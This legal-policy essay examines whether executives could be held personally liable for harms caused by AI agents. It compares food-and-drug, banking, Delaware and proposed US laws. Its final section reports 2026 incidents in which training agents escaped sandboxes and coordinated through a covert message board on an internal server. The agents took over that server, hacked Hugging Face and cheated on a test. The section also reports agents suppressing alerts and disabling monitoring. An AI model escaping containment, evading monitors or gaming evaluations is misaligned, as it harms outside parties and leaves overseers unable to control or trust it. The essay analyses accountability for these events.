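Participants blamed both developers and users heavily, which is some evidence that blaming one group does not excuse the other. Blaming the machine may be a greater danger. Lima and colleagues note that scholars worry AI systems could become "responsibility shields" that take the blame humans deserve. They also cite earlier experiments in which people blamed autonomous systems more than systems that relied on human input. If that holds for today's AI agents, a company could benefit from describing an accident as the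 agent's own decision.

These results are only indirect evidence about executives. The studies concerned systems that make decisions about people, not agents that work alone for hours. Designers and users are also closer to the harm than a chief executive who received an incomplete dashboard, and the researchers did not ask about managers who failed to supervise. And a survey cannot settle who deserves blame, since most people could be wrong.

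The finding that people blame users more when a decision seems more harmful suggests that jurors may also blame an executive more after a disastrous accident than after a minor one, even if the neglect was identical. Legislatures could limit this by making failure to supervise an offence whether or not damage follows, so that jurors would not need to hear about the damage before deciding the executive's guilt.

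## Laws and bills that hold executives personally liable

Since 1943, American food and drug law has punished executives for failing to supervise, under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the executive knew anything was wrong, which makes the doctrine stricter than any version of command responsibility, though its penalties are usually much lighter.

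### Drugs, rats and eggs

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers and shipped them to doctors under its own label. Some shipments were mislabelled or below standard. Prosecutors charged the company and Dotterweich under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, although he had taken no personal part in the shipments. The jury convicted him but could not agree on a verdict for the company. The judge fined him and put him on probation for 60 days.

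The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that Congress had chosen to put the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger", since buyers of drugs cannot protect themselves. He left prosecutors, judges and juries to decide who stands in such a relation. Frank Murphy wrote the dissent and Wiley Rutledge joined it, a little over two years before both dissented in Yamashita's case. Murphy made much the same objection in both cases, that guilt is personal and the majority was punishing a man without proof that he had done anything wrong.

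*United States v. Park* (1975) made the rule more precise. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told him about unsanitary conditions in the company's Philadelphia warehouse. Its inspectors then found rats in the Baltimore warehouse, and the agency wrote to him about them in January 1972. Park consulted his vice president for legal affairs, who told him the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. When the inspectors returned in March, conditions had improved, but there were still signs of rodents and some of the food was contaminated. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial. The jury convicted him on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 on each.

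The Supreme Court upheld this conviction by six votes to three. Prosecutors had to prove that Park's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that he had failed to do so. The majority described a duty to look for violations and fix them, and a duty to set up measures that prevent them. Park's knowledge was not an element of the offence, but at trial the Philadelphia warning undermined his claim that he could reasonably rely on his staff, because the same staff had already let him down once.

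An executive can argue in his defence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. If he produces some evidence of this, prosecutors must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The defence rarely works. In *United States v. Starr* (1976), an officer of a food company argued that mice had fled into his warehouse when a neighbour ploughed a field, and that a janitor had ignored instructions to deal with them. The federal appeals court thought both problems were foreseeable, and said that an officer must anticipate the failings of the people he delegates to.

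For decades, most people assumed that executives convicted under the doctrine would only pay fines. That changed with the case of Jack DeCoster, who owned the Iowa company Quality Egg, and his son Peter, who helped run it. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak. Health officials confirmed nearly 2,000 illnesses and estimated that up to 56,000 people might have been infected. The DeCosters pleaded guilty to misdemeanours as responsible corporate officers, without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine.

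In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld the DeCosters' prison terms by two votes to one. According to the lead opinion, they were punished for their own failure to prevent the violation, not for what their employees had done. The Yugoslavia tribunal's judges came to describe a commander's fault in a similar way. One judge in the majority relied on findings that the DeCosters had been negligent. The dissenting judge thought it unconstitutional to imprison anyone without proof of a guilty mind.

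The doctrine would make the invented case much easier to prosecute. Suppose a statute made it an offence for a frontier developer's model to damage outside computers. The vice president and the chief executive could each have closed the internet connection, so neither was powerless, and prosecutors would not have to prove who read which summary. The research lead's breach of company policy would not excuse either executive, just as the janitor's disobedience did not excuse the officer in *Starr*.

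But no such statute exists, and the responsible corporate officer doctrine cannot create one. The doctrine applies to laws that punish a violation without proof of a guilty mind, or that expressly mention officers, as the Clean Water Act does. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, does neither.

A rule like Park's seems fair enough when the penalty is a $250 fine for a rat infestation that has lasted months, but it is much harder to justify when the penalty is a long prison term for an accident that experts might not have foreseen. The FDA seems to recognise this, as its published criteria for bringing these cases include whether the violation was obvious, whether it was serious and whether it was part of a pattern.

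### The British rules for senior bankers

After the financial crisis of 2008, the regulator fined only one executive of HBOS, one of several large banks that British taxpayers had rescued, because the others could say that the decisions were collective or that somebody else was in charge. Parliament responded with a regime that took effect for banks in March 2016.

Under this regime, each senior manager has a written statement of their responsibilities. If the bank breaks a regulatory requirement in one of those areas, the "duty of responsibility" lets regulators penalise the manager for not taking the steps that a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Parliament originally made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped that rule before it took effect, so the burden of proof is on the regulator. The penalties are civil, mainly fines and public censure,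 and regulators can also ban people from the industry.

The same reforms created a crime, in section 36 of the Financial Services (Banking Reform) Act 2013. Prosecutors must prove four things about the senior manager:

- The manager took or agreed to a decision about how the bank did business, or failed to take available steps to stop that decision.
- The manager was aware that carrying it out might cause the bank to fail.
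- The manager's conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected of someone in that position.
- Carrying out the decision did cause the bank to fail.

The maximum sentence is seven years in prison.

Nobody is publicly known to have been prosecuted for this crime in its first decade. Few British banks have failed in that time, and when one does, prosecutors have to trace the failure to a particular decision rather than to the economy or a panic among depositors. By the mid-2020s, no manager was publicly known to have been penalized for breaching the duty of responsibility itself, and the regulators' few successes relied on separate rules of conduct.

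One of those cases, at the bank TSB, has an obvious parallel in AI companies. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. In 2023 regulators fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620. He had accepted a supplier's assurance that it was ready without making sure the bank had checked the supplier's own subcontractors. Regulators did not claim that he knew the system would fail.

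The small number of penalties doesn't prove that the regime has failed. A manager who knows exactly what he will be blamed for may be more careful, but that effect is hard to measure and doesn't appear in enforcement statistics. The most useful part for AI companies is probably the written statement, because it would settle in advance which of an engineer's two bosses has to stop a dangerous training run. The section 36 offence would need more adaptation because it requires awareness of a risk. That requirement is sensible for a crime with a maximum sentence of seven years, but it would exclude a chief executive whose dashboard left out the test result.

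### Directors and officers in Delaware

Many American AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are Delaware corporations, so Delaware's duty of oversight already applies to the people who run them. The duty comes from the 1996 *Caremark* decision. Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million to resolve charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice the payments. Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement that required no payment from the directors, but said that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a reporting system that informs them of serious violations.

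In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) the Delaware Supreme Court adopted the rule and said directors could breach it either by failing entirely to set up a reporting system or by having one and consciously ignoring its reports. Both require bad faith, so ordinary negligence is not enough. Allen called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Plaintiffs have done better when the danger was central to the business. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people. The Delaware Supreme Court let the resulting lawsuit continue in 2019 because the board had no committee, schedule or procedure for hearing about food safety. Boeing's directors faced similar claims after two 737 MAX crashes and settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Such insurance makes civil liability a weaker deterrent than prison, which executives cannot insure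 against.

Until January 2023 it was unclear whether the duty of oversight also covered officers, the executives who run a company day to day. That month, Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that it did, in a shareholder lawsuit against David Fairhurst, who had been the global head of human resources at McDonald's. The shareholders alleged that Fairhurst had ignored widespread sexual harassment at the company and had harassed employees himself. Under the ruling, an officer's duty usually covers only their own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company. Officers must also report serious warning signs to the people above them, and an especially alarming sign may oblige them to speak up about something outside their department. Laster dismissed the case in March after finding that the shareholders had no adequate claim against the directors.

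The ruling covers officers like the hypothetical vice president, who neither acted on the test result nor passed it on. But shareholders would have to prove that the vice president consciously ignored the warning, and if they won, the money would go to the company, not to the owners of the damaged computers.

Delaware judges have also been reluctant to apply the duty to business risks rather than violations of law. Partly for that reason, in 2022 they dismissed a claim against the directors of SolarWinds, a software company that hackers had used to reach its customers. An AI developer's failure to follow its own safety policy might look like a business risk, but California law has weakened that defence because it now requires the largest developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

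Lawsuits also require shareholders who are willing to sue. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic publicly filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026 and that its seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes. Public investors could bring an oversight claim even though they could not outvote the founders.

### Whom current AI law punishes

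The statutes written specifically for frontier AI penalise companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from the developer of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and imposes similar duties, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. None of the three laws penalises executives for failing to supervise.

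In the invented case, California might fine the company $1 million because the research lead broke the cyber-risk limit, provided the limit was part of the company's published framework. The vice president would owe nothing. California also passed two laws in September 2026, SB 813 on certifying AI evaluators and AB 1405 on registering AI auditors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). These laws may produce better evidence of what executives had been told, but they do not regulate the executives themselves.

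The White House accord carries no legal penalty. The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed it alongside President Trump on 29 September 2026, committing their companies to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, external auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump called it "morally binding". Senator Richard Blumenthal replied that companies could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*).

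Blumenthal is right that nobody can enforce the accord directly, but it may have indirect effects. A company that advertises audits it doesn't carry out could be accused of deceiving consumers. If the auditors do their job, their findings will reach senior people in writing, and an executive who ignores them will be in a worse position under the Delaware rules.

Regulators can already use general law against individuals in some cases. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Drizly, an alcohol delivery company, over poor security that exposed the data of about 2.5 million people. The order named the chief executive, James Cory Rellas, as well as the company, and some of its obligations will apply to him if he runs another business that holds many people's data. Lau and colleagues report that in October 2026 the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security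 incidents and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. A demand for testimony is not an accusation, and the FTC cannot send anyone to prison.

Florida has sued both OpenAI and Sam Altman personally. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes the case as a consumer protection claim. The state wants a court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe. Florida still has to show that Altman is legally responsible for what the company did.

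### What the AI Agent Accountability Act would punish

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat from Connecticut, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026, after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face and probed government websites. The bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, it has three main parts:

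- Operators would be liable if they knowingly run an AI agent that recklessly causes hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be criminally and civilly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent was capable of hacking and did not put reasonable safeguards in place.
- The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to stop operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence.

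The bill responds to a real gap in existing law. Dickinson Wright points out that the law covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation, so a company whose agent broke in on its own initiative can say that nobody intended it. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also told a Senate subcommittee the day before the announcement that the need to prove intent, a standard written for human offenders, could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

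Taken literally, the operator rule applies only if the agent causes damage "recklessly", but recklessness is a state of mind, and the law does not recognise one in software. Hawley's own account makes more sense. He wrote in the *Washington Post*, as quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users would be liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". On that reading, prosecutors would have to prove that the human operator was reckless. A company that runs its own agents in training would presumably be both their developer and their operator, so prosecutors could choose between the two rules.

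The developer rule uses nearly the same words as the statutes of the Yugoslavia and Rwanda tribunals, "knew or had reason to know". American lawyers understand the phrase much as the Čelebići appeal judges did. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, likewise ties it to information that a person already has and distinguishes it from "should know". If courts follow that usage, the bill would not require developers to test their agents for hacking ability.

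That loophole would rarely matter for a frontier developer. The tribunals required notice of subordinates' crimes, whereas the bill requires notice only of a capability. The leading companies test their models' hacking ability and publish the results, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. Smaller companies that build agents on somebody else's model might have a better defence, unless they had learned of the capability from the supplier's documents.

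Most cases against a frontier developer would depend on whether its safeguards were reasonable. A trial court would probably look at industry practice and official advice. In October 2026 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in the training and testing of advanced agents. Lau and colleagues report that the agencies urged developers to limit agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. A prosecutor could still ask a company why it had ignored these practices.

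In the invented case, the company had a sensible safeguard on paper but left the connection open for almost three weeks. The defence could argue that the policy was the safeguard and one employee broke it. I doubt that would succeed, because a rule that one person can break without triggering any response is a weak safeguard against a model that can hack.

### Whether executives could go to prison under it

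Murphy said the bill "forces the heads of big AI companies to develop responsibly or face prison time". But according to MeriTalk's summary of the terms, operators and developers would be liable, and the summary includes no provision about chief executives, officers or directors. Hawley's outline is also about charging companies and users.

Prison is possible in principle because the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act already applies to individuals as well as companies and carries prison terms. If the bill defined a "developer" as any person who develops an agent, a prosecutor could try to charge an executive who had personally designed the safeguards or ordered staff to leave them out. An executive who deliberately helped with an offence could also be charged as an accomplice. An executive who merely failed to intervene would be harder to prosecute, because the duty to provide safeguards would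 normally belong to the company as developer, and failing to perform somebody else's duty is not usually a crime.

The responsible corporate officer doctrine might fill that gap, but a judge would have good reasons not to apply it. The Supreme Court developed the doctrine for food and drug misdemeanours. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Court was reluctant to read a felony as requiring no guilty mind, partly because the penalty was severe. Congress could remove the doubt by adding officers to the definition, as it did in the Clean Water Act.

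Prosecutors would also have to show what each executive knew. Some American courts can treat a company as knowing everything its employees collectively know, which avoids the problem of many hands, but this method cannot be used against an individual.

Murphy's claim is therefore best read as what he wants the bill to do. To do that reliably, the bill would need a provision making officers liable if they had authority over the agent's safeguards, knew or had reason to know of the danger, and did not act. That provision would be close to command responsibility, with a failure of safeguards in place of the subordinate's crime.

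Some other proposals would punish individuals. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence, and Common Dreams reports that individuals could face up to 20 years in prison under it. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill would also make deploying models that destroy civilian populations a crime called "crimes against humanity". The Rome Statute uses the same term but requires an attack on civilians, which Khanna's bill would not. As described, his bill would punish the research lead more readily than her superiors, because she bypassed the safeguard.

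Like the state laws, most of the remaining federal proposals penalise the company. Under Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, for example, a company that defied an emergency shutdown order could owe $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Act covers only systems that a company offers to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hawley–Murphy bill has no such exception in MeriTalk's account, which matters because several of the 2026 incidents happened in training or testing.

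### The arguments, and who makes them

Hawley told the subcommittee that companies would give more attention to how they train their agents if they knew they were liable for the damage. He also complained that AI executives warn of catastrophe while asking for an antitrust exemption and a role in writing the rules. He and Murphy had a political interest too, as AI was a major issue in the midterm elections a month later. That doesn't make the argument about incentives wrong, since companies that risk only a $1 million penalty might well decide that a delay would cost more.

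Giorgos Tsetis, an investor who co-founded the hair growth supplement company Nutrafol, makes the fullest case for personal liability. In *no one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) says that the fear of personal legal responsibility kept him awake and made him look for problems that were not on any checklist. Supplements come under the same food and drug law as Park's warehouse, so he was working under the responsible corporate officer doctrine. He wants consequences for leaders who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore or underfund their safety teams, or hide problems, but not for every failure. He leaves open whether the liability should be civil or criminal.

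Tsetis discloses investments in Anthropic and xAI. He would lose money if the law ruined those companies, which makes his support for it more credible, but he also has a commercial reason to favour it because he believes accountability would win customers' trust. He exaggerates when he says that nothing yet holds the people at the top personally accountable, since Delaware's rules and the Drizly order both do so to some extent. One founder's memory of sleepless nights is weak evidence that personal liability makes products safer, and the DeCosters sold contaminated eggs even though they were subject to the same law.

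Opponents mostly talk about China. At the hearing, Senators Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed the need to stay competitive, and Trump has repeatedly rejected further regulation for similar reasons. RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece on a conservative site, also objects on principle, comparing the bill to making a car manufacturer pay for a robbery because the robbers drove away in one of its cars.

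The comparison works fairly well when a customer deliberately uses an agent to hack someone. It fails when a company's own agent breaks into a computer during the company's own training run, because no third party is in the robber's position. The worry about competition is more serious, but how serious depends on the safeguard. Closing an internet connection is a small burden, but the burden would be much larger if courts came to demand months of extra testing before every run. "Reasonable safeguards" is vague enough that companies could not be sure which of these courts would require.

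Lawyers raised a narrower objection at an October panel for congressional staff, where participants warned against assuming that a developer had criminal intent because its agent did something unlawful (Keith 2026, *Panel*). Some also discussed compulsory insurance as another way to deal with catastrophic losses. The bill partly addresses the warning about intent, because prosecutors would have to prove both notice and a failure of safeguards. But "had reason to know" plus an unreasonable safeguard is roughly negligence, which is a low threshold for a felony. Ohm encouraged Congress to go further than the bill in one respect and adopt strict liability for developers, which is easier to defend as a basis for compensation than for imprisonment.

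The companies have been careful in public. OpenAI told Roll Call that it looked forward to working with Hawley on federal legislation that "materially raises the safety bar", but it did not commit to a position on this bill. Anthropic circulated its own draft to a few congressional offices in October. Lau and colleagues report that under the draft, the Commerce Department could ask a court to block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. The Hugging Face attack would have fallen far below these thresholds. The draft would also override some state laws, including SB 53. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said that it would revise the part on state laws and reconsider the thresholds. Lau and colleagues' accounts of the draft mention no personal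 liability for executives, which is unsurprising because an AI company wrote it.

Law firms also have interests here. Dickinson Wright advises businesses, and its article is partly a warning to clients that one large AI provider's new contract terms make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a clause can decide whether the provider or the customer bears a loss, but it cannot transfer a criminal conviction and does not bind an outsider whose computers the agent damaged.

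### Where the bill stood in December 2026

The bill had not become law. On 9 November Dickinson Wright was still writing about what would happen if it passed, and on 18 November Crowell & Moring listed it among the proposals the next Congress might take up. Unpassed bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the senators will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

The bill's prospects are better than they were in October, but still modest. Democrats won both chambers in November, with 56 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They are four short of the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster, so Republican allies like Hawley would matter. Trump could also veto the bill. If it is reintroduced, supporters who share Murphy's aim could add the missing provision on officers.

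### The five models compared

The table lists the duty of oversight in *Caremark* and the McDonald's ruling as one rule. The last column is based on MeriTalk's account of the bill.

| | Rome Statute, Article 28(b) | *Park* | UK offence, section 36 | *Caremark* and McDonald's | AI Agent Accountability Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Effective authority and control over subordinates, and responsibility for the activity | Responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation | A senior manager who made the decision or could have tried to stop it | Directors for the company; officers usually for their own area | Developing or operating the agent; no rule on officers reported |
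| Knowledge | Knew of the crimes, or consciously disregarded clear information about them | None required | Aware that the decision might cause the bank to fail | Bad faith: no real attempt at oversight, or consciously ignoring warnings | Developers: knew or had reason to know of hacking ability. Operators: knowingly ran the agent |
| Required action | All necessary and reasonable measures to prevent, repress or report | Find, correct and prevent violations, unless powerless to do so | Conduct not far below what could reasonably be expected | A good-faith effort to set up reporting and respond to warnings; officers must also report upward | Developers: reasonable safeguards against hacking. Operators: not deploying agents recklessly |
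| Underlying wrong | An international crime by a subordinate | A violation of food and drug law, with no guilty employee needed | A decision that causes the bank to fail, which need not be a crime | Usually a violation of law that harms the company | Hacking damage or loss caused by an agent |
| Penalty | Up to 30 years in prison, or life in the gravest cases | Up to one year in prison for a first offence, and fines | Up to seven years in prison, and fines | Damages paid to the company, often by insurers | Criminal and civil liability, and court orders; prison for executives uncertain |

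## The 2026 AI agent incidents tested against the doctrine

In 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers during training and testing, although nobody is known to have told them to. The best documented case is the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the breach and let outside researchers investigate part of the incident.

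### How OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face

In its technical report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI describes signs of trouble from the spring onwards. On 8 May an agent in a training run needed files from the internet but had no access. It tried and failed to get out through an internal server that supplied software packages. Four days later another agent left a note on the server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found the notes and added their own, so the server became an unplanned message board. By 26 May agents were using the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access.

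Most of what followed happened during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI runs this test without the safeguards in its public products, to measure the most a model can do, and relies on a closed environment, called a sandbox, to contain the agents. On 26 June agents taking the test gained administrator control of the package server. Monitoring software raised an alert the next day. On-call staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 4 July the agents' activity crashed the server. Responders discovered the takeover on 5 July, took the server offline and replaced it with a rebuilt version with tighter restrictions. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

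Agents were back on the internet by 8 July. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face's production systems, using credentials they had found online and flaws in the company's software, and downloaded four private code repositories. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board that week. Greenblatt was one of three people who investigated the incident for METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. They found that the agents had worked out within four hours how to cheat on the test, and then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept the cheat.

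Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the next day whether its data was safe. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's responders to agents attacking the company's internal systems. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the attack (Willison 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

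OpenAI has an obvious interest in how people understand these events, and the outside investigation provides little of the missing information that matters here. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to their report, which beSpacific (2026) reprinted. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. They studied the agents' behaviour, which OpenAI's managers could hardly have explained by themselves. But a case against a superior would depend on human decisions between late May and 7 July, when most of the warnings arrived. A commenter on the forum version of the report called for the kind of access and editorial independence that American air crash investigators have, and that criticism seems right for questions about executives.

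### Who could have stopped the tests

The agents cannot commit crimes, so they could not be anyone's subordinates under the doctrine. Control therefore has to mean control over the staff who ran the tests. Someone at OpenAI had the power to stop the tests, since responders took the package server offline on 5 July and began shutting down ExploitGym within about five and a half hours of the alert on 19 July.

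It is much less clear who held that power before the breach. OpenAI reports that on-call staff "advised" against stopping the run in June, which suggests that the decision belonged to someone else, but OpenAI does not say what position that person held. It also does not say who approved testing this model without the usual safeguards, or who allowed the tests to resume on 7 July. The answers are probably in the approval records and the incident response plan in force that week.

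OpenAI has since promised to "clarify decision rights" over matters such as pausing work and isolating systems. If staff had not known who could stop a test, that would help the defence of the junior people who let it run, but not of the executives responsible for settling the question. Responsibility may have been unclear partly because the problem crossed departments. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment, the work of making models do what their developers intend, as of security. The heads of research and security could each have regarded agents breaking into a server as the other's problem.

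The chief executive almost certainly had effective control over everyone involved. But the chief executive's formal role in OpenAI's safety policy concerns decisions to deploy models, and OpenAI never intended to deploy this one. A model built only for research might therefore have reached a dangerous test without anyone in senior leadership having to approve the test. OpenAI says its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee have reviewed the repairs, but it would be useful to know whether either had reviewed the tests.

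### Which warnings reached whom

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises the technical report as showing that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Superior responsibility depends partly on which people had each warning.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Who is known to have had it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | An internal team | Whether the team told anyone senior |
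| 27 June | An alert about activity that staff traced to the hacking test | Staff on call | Who received their advice and decided to continue |
| 5 July | Agents' administrator control of an internal server | Incident responders | What their superiors heard before tests resumed |
| 19–20 July | Agents attacking OpenAI's systems, and the link to Hugging Face | Responders, then executive leadership | When the first report reached the chief executive |

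OpenAI's most important statement about knowledge is that, when it repaired the server in early July, the message board and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Those leaders may still have known about the takeover itself, which was arguably more alarming. Staff on call had identified the message board on 27 June. If the leaders still did not know about it on 5 July, the information had failed to reach them, much as the test result failed to reach the chief executive in the invented case.

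Any leader who knew on 5 July that agents in a hacking test had seized an internal server probably had reason to know that the agents might attack someone else. The defence could cite the Krnojelac ruling, which held that knowing about beatings does not automatically give a warden notice of torture, and argue that breaking into the company's own server differs from attacking an outsider. That argument would be weak if the leader also knew that agents had been using the server to reach the internet.

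Conscious disregard is harder to show. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI on 16 November, alleges that the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. Ignoring a sign could be conscious disregard, but missing one is at most negligence. The state can sue a company without choosing between the two, but a prosecutor charging a civilian superior would have to choose. The best evidence would be messages from 5 to 7 July, especially any objecting to resuming the tests.

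California also alleges that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). If that is true and a particular executive was behind it, a court might infer that the executive was avoiding bad news. A general reluctance among employees to speak up would prove much less about any one person.

The complaint also relies on OpenAI's warnings, over nearly a decade, about AI-powered cyberattacks. Those warnings are general information, like the news of massacres in Bagilishema's case. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, which are also general information. This information would have justified closer supervision, but it did not show that a particular test had gone wrong. An executive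 who received the alert of 27 June would have known that one had.

### Measures before the breach

A fair assessment of OpenAI's measures has to avoid the hindsight the appeal judges criticised in Bemba's case. Three measures were available before 11 July.

On 27 June, staff could have stopped the run. They knew that agents were using the server to communicate and to reach other parts of the network, and stopping one test would have caused little disruption. But they may have had no sign yet that the agents had administrator control or would attack an outside company. Their decision to let it continue looks like a mistake, though perhaps an understandable one, since staff would expect unusual network activity in a hacking test.

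Leaving the tests off after 5 July is a better candidate. By then responders had found the takeover, and the internal team had seen forbidden internet access weeks earlier. OpenAI's defence is that it did act. It removed shared credentials, blocked the vulnerable parts of the server and told the server's developer about the flaw. The agents later escaped through a separate, previously unknown flaw.

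These were real repairs, and a court should not dismiss them because they failed. But the agents had just shown that they could find unknown flaws in this server, so closing one gave little reason to think they would not find another. OpenAI still restarted the tests after only two days. A careful superior would probably have kept them off until someone had worked out how the agents had taken over the server and what they had done with it. The model was not heading for release, so waiting another week would have delayed research but not a product. Causation would also be easy to prove, because the agents could not have attacked anyone while the tests were off.

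OpenAI could also have used better monitoring. It now runs software that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes down before it acts. The company estimates that this software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. NPR reports that OpenAI has admitted it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If those researchers had asked for such monitoring and an executive had refused, their request would be strong evidence against that executive. But an alert only helps if staff act on it, and on 27 June they had investigated one and left the test running.

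Responders acted fairly quickly once they understood what was happening in July. They began stopping the test on 19 July and blocked it completely on 20 July. OpenAI reports that it had shut down all work involving the research model's family by 23 July, and that it stopped all training and use of the model itself on 25 July. On 29 July it found and shut down another version that it had missed.

### The training pauses and the shelved release

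OpenAI paused much more of its work over the next two months. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced that it had paused the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for deployment for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

These pauses came too late to prevent the July breach, but they count as measures against a repetition. For that purpose, the changes the company made during a pause matter more than its length, since a training run that resumes unchanged is as dangerous as it was before.

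On 20 September, an agent in a training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours until human reviewers intervened, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. If so, detection was much faster than in July, when the agents had been on the internet for eleven days before the alert that led to the shutdown. Stopping the run was still slow, although OpenAI had said in August that it was building software to end evaluations automatically when staff did not answer an alert. Less than four weeks had passed since then, and this was a training run, not an evaluation. But executives knew about the July breach by September, so they could no longer say that an escape was hard to foresee. If the agent had done serious damage in those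 two hours, the case against senior people would have been much stronger than the case over Hugging Face.

Later in September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models, and would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. As announced, this is close to the broadest preventive measure a developer can take short of closing down. It also shows that executives can halt nearly all dangerous work at once, which would make it difficult for them to deny effective control. American courts generally do not allow later precautions as proof of earlier negligence, but they can allow them as proof of control if a defendant disputes it.

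Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that California's complaint cites an October finding by OpenAI that agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An executive who has read that finding cannot reasonably rely on alerts alone, and would need a control beyond the agents' reach for stopping a run.

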